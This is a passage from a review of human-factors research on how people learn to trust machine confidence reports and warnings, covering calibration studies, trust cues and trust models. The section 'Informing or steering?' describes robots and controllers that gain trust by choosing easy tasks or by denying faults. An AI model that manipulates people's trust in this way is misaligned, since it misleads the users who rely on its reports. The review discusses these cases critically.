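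Warmsley and colleagues suspect that the displays failed because the scores were poor, since Ingram's classifier reported its softmax probability. On average, the scores were close to the classifier's actual accuracy. They averaged no more than 53.6% in any set of pictures, and the classifier was right half the time. So if poor scores were the problem, they probably did not separate right answers from wrong ones well. Ingram and colleagues offer other explanations. People may have found the formats hard to read, they could often identify the picture themselves, and the classifier's frequent errors may have mattered more to them than the displays did.

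The two experiments differ in too many ways to settle the matter:

| | Ingram and colleagues | Warmsley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| Person sees the machine's label | Before deciding | After deciding |
| Machine asks for help | No | Yes |
| Comparison | Softmax confidence against none | Trained self-assessment against softmax |

The last row matters most. Every participant at HRL saw some kind of confidence score, so the experiment shows that a good score is better than a poor one, but it didn't test whether showing a score is better than showing none. The softmax scores may have reduced trust below what it would have been with no score, and the trained scores may only have brought it back to that level.

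Research at the US Air Force Research Laboratory offers some support for Warmsley's explanation. Alarcon, Jessup and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, had 130 people recruited online monitor one of two image classifiers, only one of which had well-calibrated confidence. Bennette, who also worked on that experiment, and co-authors write in a related paper that a model's performance matters most to trust, but that accurate confidence raises trust when performance drops. If that is right, accurate confidence should have made a difference for Ingram's classifier, which was wrong half the time. The fact that Ingram's scores made no difference would then suggest that the problem was the scores rather than the classifier's low accuracy. Repeating Ingram's experiment with trained confidence scores, and changing nothing else, would test this directly.

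## What happens when the machine's report is wrong?

Ingram's confidence displays may have failed because the classifier's scores did not separate right answers from wrong ones. That is one of four faults a report can have. An overconfident report overstates the machine's chances of success, and an underconfident one understates them. An unrelated report has no connection with the machine's results. A reversed report gives higher confidence when the machine is more likely to fail. The table shows each fault in an invented machine that reports either 60% or 90% confidence in every case.

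| Report | Success in cases marked 60% | Success in cases marked 90% | What a partner should learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 60% | 90% | To take the marks at face value |
| Overconfident | 40% | 70% | To subtract 20 points |
| Underconfident | 68% | 98% | To add 8 points |
| Unrelated | 75% | 75% | To ignore the marks |
| Reversed | 90% | 60% | To read the marks backwards |

Confidence reports that are too high, too low or reversed still separate easier cases from harder ones, so a human partner who knows the pattern loses no information. If the reports are unrelated to the machine's performance on each case, she can rely only on its average performance and does best to ignore the reports. Participants in Conlon's robot study followed random labels, but they had only about four tasks in which to discover that the labels were random. To learn any of these corrections, a partner has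 to see how cases turn out, and the fault has to stay the same for long enough.

### Fifty trials with a distorted score

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, measured how well people learn such corrections. They recruited 200 people online and gave each of them 50 trials. In each trial, a participant watched coloured dots move for one second, saw which colour the AI picked as most numerous and how confident it was, and then judged whether the AI was correct. Participants saw the answer immediately and earned a one-cent bonus for each correct judgement. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. Because the AI was right half the time, nobody could do well by always accepting or always rejecting its answer.

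Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each participant to one of four patterns of confidence. The table gives the median score for right and wrong answers under each pattern, and the share of participants' judgements that were correct in the first and last ten trials.

| Pattern | Score when AI is right | Score when AI is wrong | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
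| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

The AI's overconfidence misled people at first. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the early trials but only 19% by the end, when they also recognised 92% of its right ones. They finished as accurate as the people shown standard confidence scores, and so did the people shown underconfident scores.

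The reversed scores were much harder to learn. People began below chance because they took high confidence as a good sign. Their final average was 69%, but it combined people who had learned the reversal with many who had not. Li and Steyvers counted anyone who got 60% or less of the last 20 trials right as a non-learner. In the reversed group 44% were non-learners, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. The successful learners came to treat high confidence as a bad sign and low confidence as a good one. The non-learners mostly stopped responding to the score, which would have been right if it were unrelated to accuracy, but here it meant ignoring very informative scores.

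To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers fitted a model with two quantities that change after each trial. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the participant's belief that it is right, then

log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*))

The intercept *b* is baseline trust, and the slope *w* is sensitivity to the score. At the start *b* averaged 0.60, so people expected an AI that reported 50% to be right about 65% of the time. By the last trial *b* had fallen to −1.9 in the overconfident group and risen to 2.5 in the underconfident group, so people now expected an AI that reported 50% to be right about 13% of the time in the first group and 92% in the second. Learning a reversed scale requires *w* to change sign. After the AI's errors, *w* changed about 30 times as fast in people who learned the reversed scale as in those who didn't.

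The task was easier than most real ones. The scores separated right from wrong so cleanly that a perfect observer could have judged 97% of trials correctly, whereas scores from real classifiers often overlap, as the softmax scores did in Warmsley's plots. Even the "standard" scores were not calibrated in the usual sense. A standard score of 60% meant that the AI was right about 96% of the time, calculated from the distributions that Li and Steyvers give. Participants mainly needed to learn a cut-off, such as "believe it from 80% up". They also got immediate feedback, had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's, and finished in about nine minutes. No group saw scores unrelated to the AI's accuracy, so the experiment cannot show how quickly people give up on a useless report.

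### When nobody marks the answers

In ordinary use, the human partner often doesn't learn whether the machine was right. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify photographs as New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each person answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their mind. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its confidence averaged 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third. After ten practice photographs without feedback, only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised it as such, and most thought its confidence was about right.

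Their trust ratings did not differ significantly either, but their accuracy gains did. Over the next 30 photographs, advice from the calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points. The gain was only 7.2 points with the overconfident AI, because people accepted more wrong answers, and 6.5 points with the underconfident AI, because they rejected more right ones.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants which kind of AI they had and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters then described the AI's confidence correctly, but their results were no better. People with the overconfident AI accepted fewer wrong answers than those in the first experiment but rejected more right ones. The advice raised their accuracy by 8.0 points, not significantly more than the 7.2 in the first experiment. It would have been sensible to subtract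 ten points from each confidence score, but they also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before.

The wording of the warning may have contributed to this, because its example of an overconfident AI claimed 90% and achieved 70%, twice the gap participants faced. Practice on ten photographs could not have taught them the real ten-point gap, since even a well-calibrated AI that reports 80% will get seven or fewer out of ten right about 32% of the time. Li and Steyvers's participants had five times as much feedback and much larger distortions to detect.

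### How trust recovers after confident errors

A machine's reports may also be accurate for a while, then badly wrong, then accurate again, as might happen when a car passes through an unusual patch of fog. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied such episodes with a betting game. Participants saw an invented question with an AI's answer and its confidence, judged whether the answer was correct, and bet up to ten cents on their judgement. They then learned whether they had won.

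On normal questions, the AI was right 70% of the time, and it was always right when its confidence was above 55%. One group saw 60 normal questions. A second group saw ten normal questions, then five that the AI got wrong with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more normal ones. After the errors, the second group bet about five cents a question, compared with seven in the first group, and correctly judged whether the AI was right 78% of the time, compared with 89%.

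Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors. The table shows average bets and the share of correct judgements up to question 40 and afterwards, and earnings per question after the errors ended.

| Confident errors | Bet, up to question 40 | Correct, up to question 40 | Bet, after question 40 | Correct, after question 40 | Earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 92% | 6.8¢ | 92% | 5.3¢ |
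| 1 | 6.2¢ | 87% | 6.4¢ | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 84% | 5.9¢ | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 86% | 5.3¢ | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 80% | 5.5¢ | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 72% | 5.8¢ | 84% | 2.9¢ |

A single error made no statistically significant difference to people's bets. After five or more errors, people's judgement partly recovered, but their bets hardly did. This caution reduced their earnings. A correct bet gained as much as a wrong one lost, so somebody who is right 90% of the time earns most, on average, by betting the full ten cents on every question. Even the people who saw no confident errors bet too little to maximise their earnings.

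Distrust also spread to the kind of question without errors. When the errors were all in mathematics questions or all in trivia questions, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected kind and by 0.53 cents on the other. In Lee and See's terms, people's trust had some functional specificity, since it fell more on the affected kind, but it still fell on both.

Five correct answers given with low confidence did less damage than five confident errors, but people who saw them still later earned about a cent less per question than the control group. The comparison isn't quite even, because people have less reason to be surprised by a correct answer when an AI is usually right.

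These results are consistent with Li and Steyvers's once we consider how long the fault lasted. Their scores stayed distorted, so what people learned remained useful, whereas Dhuliawala's AI went back to normal and what people had learned then hurt their performance. Outside the laboratory, people rarely know whether a fault will last, so some lasting caution after five confident errors is reasonable. Dhuliawala's game also took under seven minutes on average, so it cannot show whether trust would have returned by the next day. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found a similar short-term pattern in an exploratory analysis. Trust generally rose as people watched an accurate AI, but dropped on the next task after they had trusted it and done worse as a result.

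### Can an exaggerated report help?

If people give a machine's advice too little weight, an overconfident report might push them closer to the right amount. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm, and guessing people's income from census data. Participants marked an answer on a sliding scale, saw the AI's advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The "AI" advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

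People moved their markers only about half the time, even though the advice was more accurate than they were. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained neural networks to predict these reactions, then searched for the change in stated confidence that would most improve people's final answers. The change leaves the recommended answer the same. It converts the confidence to log-odds, multiplies by one number, adds another and converts back. If both numbers are 1, a confidence of 70% becomes 86%, and no stated confidence is below 73%.

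In trials with 50 Americans per task, about half of whom saw the exaggerated scores, final accuracy improved on nearly all the tasks. The gains were larger for paintings and cities, where the advice was right about 90% and 87% of the time, than for sarcasm and income, where it was right 78% of the time. In a British trial, exaggeration added 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

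The pattern of gains suggests that the exaggeration helped because people dated 64% of paintings correctly on their own, so almost anything that made them follow the advice more often would have improved their results. The same exaggeration would do harm in a car whose sensors work less well in fog than the driver's eyes. Participants also got no feedback on individual questions, so they could not discover the exaggeration. The overconfident group in *Learning to Trust* recognized the exaggeration within 50 trials, and in Dhuliawala's game confident errors lowered people's bets for the rest of the session. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users, that they did not study how people adapt to it, and that it isn't suitable for practical use.

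Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) that calibrated confidence can leave even a perfectly rational person unable to make the best decisions, because she knows things the AI doesn't. Suppose an AI gives 70% confidence to each of 100 diagnoses and gets 70 right: 45 of the 50 that a doctor finds easy and 25 of the 50 she finds hard. The score is calibrated overall, but too low for the easy cases and too high for the hard ones. One solution is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the doctor's own confidence, which here gives 90% and 50%.

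The idea has some experimental support. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports on an online card game in which 703 players made better decisions when the AI's confidence was better aligned with their own. Adjusting the AI's confidence scores to align them with the players' improved both the alignment and the decisions. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that alignment also makes it easier to learn how best to use the two confidence levels, and data from two studies with people support this result.

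However, a person's own confidence can change when she sees the machine's. In the experiment in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants' self-confidence moved towards the AI's. Overconfident participants who had been more confident than the AI became less overconfident, while those who had been less confident than it became more so. An exaggerated report would put more people in the second group.

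### Wrong advice about ice

Learning from wrong reports is not much use to a pilot if the first one may cause a stall. Before McGuirl and Sarter tested their confidence display, Sarter and Schroeder examined the effect of inaccurate advice in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. They divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine: one with no aid, one with a status display that showed where the ice was, and one with a command display that showed how to respond. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with none. The aids were right 70% of the time.

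Both displays helped pilots when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than those without an aid. The harm was greater with commands and in unfamiliar icing conditions. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) gives stall rates of 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information, but doesn't state which display the last two figures describe.

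If those rates held across all approaches, pilots using an aid that was right 70% of the time would stall in 0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%, or about 39%, of approaches, compared with 30% without the aid. The aid would need to be right about 83% of the time to match that baseline, because a wrong report raised the stall rate roughly five times as much as a right one lowered it. These figures are rough because each group had only nine pilots, but the imbalance is too large to dismiss.

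A pilot who gets a wrong status report can still notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as it would with ice in that place, whereas a pilot who follows a wrong command acts without making that check. Sarter and Schroeder therefore preferred status displays unless an aid could be assumed to be perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, were slightly more favourable to commands, which they thought might suit emergencies that leave no time for diagnosis. But a stall on approach is such an emergency, and wrong commands were especially harmful there.

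### Why most warnings can be false

A report can be accurate in most conditions and still produce warnings that are mostly false. Suppose a machine operates in degraded conditions 2% of the time. A warning system detects 90% of this time, and gives a false alarm in 5% of normal time. Over 10,000 minutes, the results would be:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded conditions | 180 | 20 | 200 |
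| Normal conditions | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |

Only 180 of the 670 minutes with a warning, or about 27%, are in degraded conditions, because the false-alarm rate, though low, applies to 49 times as many minutes as the detection rate does. For half the warnings to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.8%. In a place with degraded conditions 20% of the time, 82% of the same system's warnings would be true, so its warnings may deserve more attention in a foggy port than in a desert city, where most of them may be false alarms.

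A warning that is true 27% of the time is still informative. It raises the chance of degraded conditions from 2% to 27%, and silence lowers it to about 0.2%. With 2.7 false minutes for each true one, responding is worthwhile if a correct response saves more than 2.7 times what a needless one costs. That is easily true of a glance at the road, but may not be true of stopping the car. (The 20 minutes without a warning may be the more dangerous error in a car.)

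People can use unreliable advice if they know how unreliable it is. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, had 41 students look for targets in simulated radar images with an aid that gave false alarms but never missed a target. The aid reported confidence of 25%, 50% or 75%, which matched the actual share of images with a target. On clear images, the students reported a target in 34%, 52% and 77% of cases respectively, so they neither always obeyed the aid nor learned to ignore it.

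High confidence from the aid also led the students to report targets that weren't there. On clear images without a target, they did this 63% of the time when the aid's confidence was 75%, compared with 36% when they had no aid. Spain and Bliss see this as a form of automation bias, in which people let the aid replace their own judgement. But some of it was sensible, because when three images in four contain a target, "target" is the better answer in doubtful cases. Answering "target" every time would have been right 75% of the time, while the published averages imply that the students were right only about 70% of the time. Describing the aid as an expert system made them more willing to agree with it on poor images, although it performed no better.

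The students had a stated probability for each image and feedback after every answer. An operator with a bare alarm has no number to adjust and often cannot tell a false alarm from a true one that came to nothing. She can change only how often she responds, so false alarms can lead to disuse. Spain and Bliss cite earlier research suggesting that false alarms can sometimes do more damage than misses. A false warning is also a kind of underconfident report, since it signals trouble when the machine is working well. The underconfident group in *Learning to Trust* learned to believe the AI despite its low scores, and could still use the lowest ones to spot its errors. An operator who learns to trust a machine despite its yes-or-no warnings has no such scores to help her spot its errors.

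## When and in what form should the machine report?

If false warnings teach people to ignore a machine, its designers have a reason to make it report less often. Each report also takes attention away from the task, and drivers in Kunze's study complained that the heartbeat display distracted them. But when a machine seldom reports, its partner acts on old information. Researchers have tried having machines report on four kinds of occasion.

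| When the machine reports | Cost in attention | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | One reading, at a quiet moment | Anything that changes after the start |
| Continuously | Repeated glances throughout the task | Changes that come while the person is looking elsewhere |
| When conditions change | One interruption per change, so many in patchy fog | Slow decline below the trigger, and trust that was wrong from the outset |
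| When the person's trust appears wrong | Interruptions only after doubtful choices | The first mistakes, and misplaced trust that does not show in behaviour |

A report before the task suits decisions made at that point, such as whether to send the robot. Conlon's event-triggered algorithm keeps such a report current without requiring anyone to watch a screen. Reporting only when a person's trust appears too high or too low is harder, because the software has to assess the person as well as the machine.

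### Inferring trust from choices

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, worked out how to detect overtrust and undertrust from a person's choices, without a questionnaire. If she hands a task to the machine, she presumably rates its chances of success above her own. The software counts this as overtrust if her own chances are in fact better. It counts doing the task by hand as undertrust if the machine is more likely to succeed. The method ignores errors of trust that don't affect the choice. For example, someone who thinks a machine is right 80% of the time when the true figure is 60% has misjudged it, but she is still right to rely on it if she would manage only 50% herself.

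They used an online drone simulator to test the method on overtrust. At each checkpoint, participants either looked for potholes in a picture of the road themselves or left the inspection to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time for the first six checkpoints. Then a thunderstorm darkened the screen and the drone's accuracy fell to 50%, while people who inspected the pictures themselves were still right about 86% of the time. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the drone's reliability could vary with the weather, and a gauge on everyone's screen always showed its current reliability.

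Participants in four of the five groups also received a cue if they chose automatic inspection in the storm after choosing it at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. One group saw a red warning triangle, one heard a falling tone, one saw a drone with cartoon eyes, and one read the sentence "This choice might not be a good idea." Of the 194 participants, 78 flew off course and ran out of time. The table gives the results for the other 116.

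| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct inspections, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Sentence | 17% | 63% | 72% |

Without a cue, people hardly changed their behaviour when the storm came. All four groups with cues inspected significantly more by hand than before, but only the cue given as a sentence produced significantly more manual inspection than no cue. The group given the sentence was also better at telling potholes from clear road. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but this group's gain is probably real because it is about as large as the extra manual inspection should produce. Inspecting 63% of checkpoints by hand at 86% accuracy, and leaving the rest to a drone that is right half the time,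 gives an overall accuracy of 73%.

Some of what the software counted as overtrust may have been a response to time pressure, since the researchers estimated that inspecting all 22 required checkpoints by hand would take 550 seconds and participants had 510. It is also unclear how much the timing of the cue mattered, because no group read the same sentence at a fixed moment, such as the start of the storm. The sentence appeared just after a participant had pressed the "Auto" button, so it effectively advised them to press the other button next time, and they could do that without lowering their opinion of the drone.

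*Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) then tested both errors with 70 people, using only the sentence. The weather changed every eight checkpoints. The table shows how much people inspected by hand.

| Order of weather | Cue | First eight | Second eight | Third eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good | No | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, storm, good | Yes | 19% | 50% | 22% |
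| Storm, good, storm | No | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, good, storm | Yes | 45% | 22% | 71% |

The evidence is again fairly strong on overtrust but weak on undertrust. When the first storm cleared, manual inspection fell by 23 points with the cue and by 14 without it. Okamura and Yamada conclude that the cue corrected undertrust because only the larger fall was statistically significant. But they did not test whether the two falls differed, and with groups of only 14 and 21 people, the nine-point gap could easily be chance.

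By the second storm, people without the cue had also learned to inspect by hand. The cue may therefore mainly speed up an adjustment that people would make anyway with a gauge and some experience. This would help explain why a continuous display helped McGuirl and Sarter's pilots, who flew 28 approaches, but not the drone operators in the first experiment.

The rule's worst weakness is that it applies only after two doubtful choices. In the storm, two automatic inspections had a 75% chance of including at least one error. That risk is tolerable when inspecting potholes, but a driver who makes one doubtful choice may not get to make a second. Okamura and Yamada suggest that a touch sensor on the steering wheel could detect reliance continuously, which would shorten the delay.

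### Predicting what a cue will do

Okamura and Yamada's rule counts wrong choices and takes no account of what the person has seen the machine do. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, tried to remedy this with the Predictive Reliance Calibrator, or Pred-RC. Before each task, a neural network trained on other people's choices estimates the probability *r* that this person will hand the task over, once with a cue and once without. The software compares both estimates with *p*, the machine's chance of success, and shows the cue if

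|*r*(without) − *p*| − |*r*(with) − *p*| > threshold

The published formula has the inequality reversed, which contradicts the accompanying explanation and examples. In one case, the machine had an 85.4% chance of success, and the network predicted a 34.9% probability that the participant would rely on it without a cue and 65.7% with one. The cue would narrow the gap between the machine's chance of success and the predicted probability of reliance from 50.5 points to 19.7, so the software showed it. The participant handed over the task, and the machine got it right.

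The task was to read distorted letters in 60 images. The machine was right on 90% of one kind of image and 60% of another, and always wrong on two kinds that were not in its training data. The cue was the machine's confidence score. For 151 participants, whose choices also trained Pred-RC's network, cues appeared at random on anywhere from none to all of the images. These participants divided the work with the machine less well when they saw fewer cues. For 52 others, Pred-RC chose when to show cues, and the number of cues made little difference, so the software seems to have left out mostly cues that people didn't need.

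The comparison is weaker than it looks because the people with random cues came from the earlier training stage and weren't recruited alongside the others. The machine's failures were also easy to spot. Of the 45 participants who commented, 21 had noticed features, such as a blue background, that marked the images to hand over. A machine whose failures have no visible sign would probably need to report more often.

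A more basic problem is that Pred-RC is designed to make the person's rate of reliance equal the machine's rate of success. Suppose the machine has a 70% chance of success and the person has an 84% chance, about the rate participants achieved by hand. She should never hand the task over. If she does so 70% of the time, as Pred-RC is designed to make her do, the team's success rate drops to about 74%. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that omitting human ability is an important limitation, and Okamura and Yamada's simpler rule is better on this point.

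### Trust as a hidden state

Other researchers assume that the machine can never observe trust directly and must keep estimating it. They use a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which extends the Markov decision processes that robots plan with to cases where the current state is uncertain. The machine holds a probability for each possible state, updates it after each observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Here the hidden state is the person's trust, and the action is how much to show the person.

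Akash, Jain and Misu (2020), in *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation*, built such a model for a car that steers and brakes by itself while the driver supervises. Sixteen people rode through simulated city junctions, some of the time with coloured boxes marking other cars and pedestrians, and ten of them produced usable data. The model has two hidden quantities, trust and workload, each either high or low. It infers trust from whether the driver leaves the car in control, and workload from where she looks. (*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) describes a similar model for a machine that gives recommendations, with acceptance and response time as the clues.)

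The car can only choose whether to display the boxes. It earns one point when trust and reliability are both high or both low, and loses one when they differ. The best policy that Akash and colleagues found displays the boxes whenever the car is unreliable. When the car is more reliable, the policy mostly hides them from a driver who is already busy, except where pedestrians are present. This takes into account the attention the boxes demand, which a rule based only on trust ignores.

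They did not test the policy on drivers, and the model's hidden "trust" state is little more than a record of who was in control. According to the fitted probabilities, a driver with low trust always took over and one with high trust almost never did. The model therefore cannot distinguish a driver who trusts the car from one who has stopped paying attention. "Reliability" is also an odd measure here, since it means how far short of the stop line the car halted.

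### Informing or steering?

A method that chooses reports for their effect on trust could also earn a machine undeserved trust. Fukuchi and Yamada describe a table-clearing robot, built by Chen and colleagues, whose software found that tackling easier objects first would earn people's trust. The robot's partner saw an unrepresentative sample of its work, even though nothing the robot did was false. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimates how people's trust changes after a robot fails and then explains, apologises or denies responsibility. Denial seems to lead people to blame something else and go on trusting the robot, so software optimised only to keep trust high would learn to deny its faults. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) describes a controller for robots that negotiate with people in traffic. The controller tracks what each person believes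 about the robot and is designed to preserve both her trust and the robot's influence over her. It penalises actions that lead her to see the robot as easy to exploit.

Akash and colleagues say they aim to align trust with reliability, not maximise it, and their scoring rule penalises high trust in an unreliable car. That is the right goal, but whoever owns the software can change it by rewriting one column of the scoring table, and the driver would see the same boxes. Their results also show that the boxes' effect on trust is hard to control. In their model, the boxes kept trust high even when the car was unreliable, yet the policy displays them in just those conditions. They argue that the boxes let the driver make an informed decision, but that is an argument for informing her regardless of the effect on her trust.

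Withholding reports is harder to defend than adding them. A person who doesn't know how Pred-RC works may take the absence of a cue to mean that nothing is wrong, even though the software has only predicted that a cue would not change her choice much. The drone experiments kept the gauge on screen throughout, so the cue drew attention to information people already had. This resolves much of the problem if the gauge is accurate.

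### Numbers, words, sounds and requests

A number gives the most detail, and engineers can check it against results, but it has to vary enough to be useful. In a pilot test, Fukuchi and Yamada found that the machine's raw confidence score guided people better than its estimated probability of success, presumably because most of the probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. Verbal labels are quicker to read but hide differences. Conlon's robot, for example, would report "very good confidence" for scores of both 0.75 and 0.99. Bars show a level at a glance, and drivers in Helldin's study took over faster with them, but people have to look at them. In Ingram's experiment, which compared colours, percentages and bar graphs directly, none of them made people better at spotting the classifier's errors.

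People can hear a sound while looking elsewhere, but other noise can mask it. Okamura and Yamada suspect this happened to their falling tone, which played amid thunder and the noise of the drone. They think the sentence worked best because it referred to the participant's choice, whereas the other cues were only general warnings. They tentatively advise that a cue should be noticeable and point to what the person can do next.

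A request for help is the plainest way to tell a person when to step in. The classifier that Warmsley and colleagues tested displayed "I Need Assistance" or "I Do Not Need Assistance", so participants had no score to interpret before they acted. The drawback is that the person can't see how doubtful the machine is and depends on where the software sets its threshold. Five ignored requests in a row would lower the first-round threshold from 50% to 25%, so somebody who was wrong to ignore the classifier would get fewer requests. Requests and pointed sentences also resemble the commands in Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, which did more harm than status displays when they were wrong. The case for using them is therefore strongest when the machine assesses itself well.

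### How finely to divide the uncertainty

A language model's answer may contain several claims, some much less reliable than others, and a single score for the whole answer can obscure which claims are weak. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether showing uncertainty for smaller parts of an answer helps. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers written by GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. Half the answers were wrong. A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each doubtful word. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding.

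| What the scores covered | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 67% | 66% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 66% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Each step | 67% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73% | 65% | 4.16 |

Shading the words made people significantly more likely to agree with the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Scores for the whole answer or for each step did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but made them less sure of their own answers.

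The step-by-step diagram reduced checking the most. People opened an estimated 0.32 links per question, compared with 0.56 without scores, and made 0.25 web searches, compared with 0.34. The researchers treat these figures as the chance of checking at all, but one of their intervals runs above 100%, so the figures may be average numbers of clicks. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer by examining its steps. People with the diagram searched more when the AI was wrong than when it was right, which suggests that they focused their effort on doubtful answers. But they had only the AI's own scores to guide them, and such scores are often overconfident. Where an error matters, less checking is a loss, even if it made no measurable difference to the results on questions this hard.

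Each level of detail used a different display and a different way of computing uncertainty, so the experiment cannot show that detail alone caused these effects. The shading reflected how likely the model was to produce each word, which is different from how likely a claim is to be true. A word in a correct sentence may get a low probability because a synonym would fit equally well. The words in a false sentence may all get high probabilities, and the sentence would then be unshaded and look safe.

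## Does an accurate report make the team perform better?

An accurate report can lead people to rely on a machine at better times without improving the team's results. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found this in a study of 72 people recruited online. Participants guessed whether individuals in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight facts about each individual, such as age and occupation, and how many people in ten with each characteristic earned that much. They made their own prediction, then chose whether to keep it or use an AI's. They earned five cents for each right answer and lost two for each wrong one.

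Half the participants also read how many times out of 10 the AI's prediction was correct on similar individuals. The stated frequencies closely matched the results, so the report was calibrated. Each participant did 20 practice cases and then 40 more, which the researchers drew equally from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%.

The display improved trust calibration, which Zhang and colleagues measured by what people did. Without it, participants switched to the AI's prediction about equally often at every level of confidence. With it, they switched much more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%, and slightly less often when it was below 60%. This was true even for participants who could not see the AI's prediction and had to hand over the case blind. But their final decisions were not significantly more accurate. (With 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed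 a gain of two or three percentage points.)

Zhang and colleagues think the display failed to improve decisions because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every confidence level. When its confidence was high, the two mostly agreed already, so trusting it more changed few answers. The person's own answer was no better when the AI's confidence was low, so low confidence alone was no reason to overrule it.

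The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding marital status from the AI and telling them it was missing. This made no significant difference, perhaps because the AI's accuracy on test data fell only from 84% to 83% without that information.

### Two people with the same score

How much a report helps depends on which cases the person gets wrong. Suppose an AI judges 100 cases, with 90% confidence in 60 of them and 55% in the other 40. It gets 54 of the first group right and 22 of the second, so its report is calibrated. Two people each get 65 of the 100 right on their own. Each then leaves the 60 high-confidence cases to the AI and judges the other 40.

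| Right answers | AI | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 high-confidence cases | 54 | 45 | 36 |
| 40 low-confidence cases | 22 | 20 | 29 |
| All 100, alone | 76 | 65 | 65 |
| All 100, with the AI | – | 74 | 83 |

The second team achieves complementarity, because it beats both the AI and the person. The first team does worse than the AI alone, although its human member responds to the report in the same way. To improve on the AI, a person has to get more than 22 of the 40 doubtful cases right. In the fog example, taking over helped because the driver was still right 85% of the time, while the machine was right only 60% of the time. Better-timed requests helped the participants at HRL because they could label almost any picture.

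The first person may still be able to help. If her 20 right answers include nine of the 18 doubtful cases that the AI gets wrong, she or the AI is right in 31 of the 40. But the AI's confidence is equally low in all 40, so she would have to recognise for herself which nine answers to overrule.

### Matching the person and the machine

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight earlier studies in which an AI explained its recommendations to people. In every one, the AI would have done better alone than with a human partner. In a study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with the AI, but the AI alone scored 87%. In Zhang's study, the team scored 73% and the AI 75%. Bansal and colleagues suspected that people could add little to AIs much more accurate than themselves, so they chose questions on which people and the AI were about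 equally accurate.

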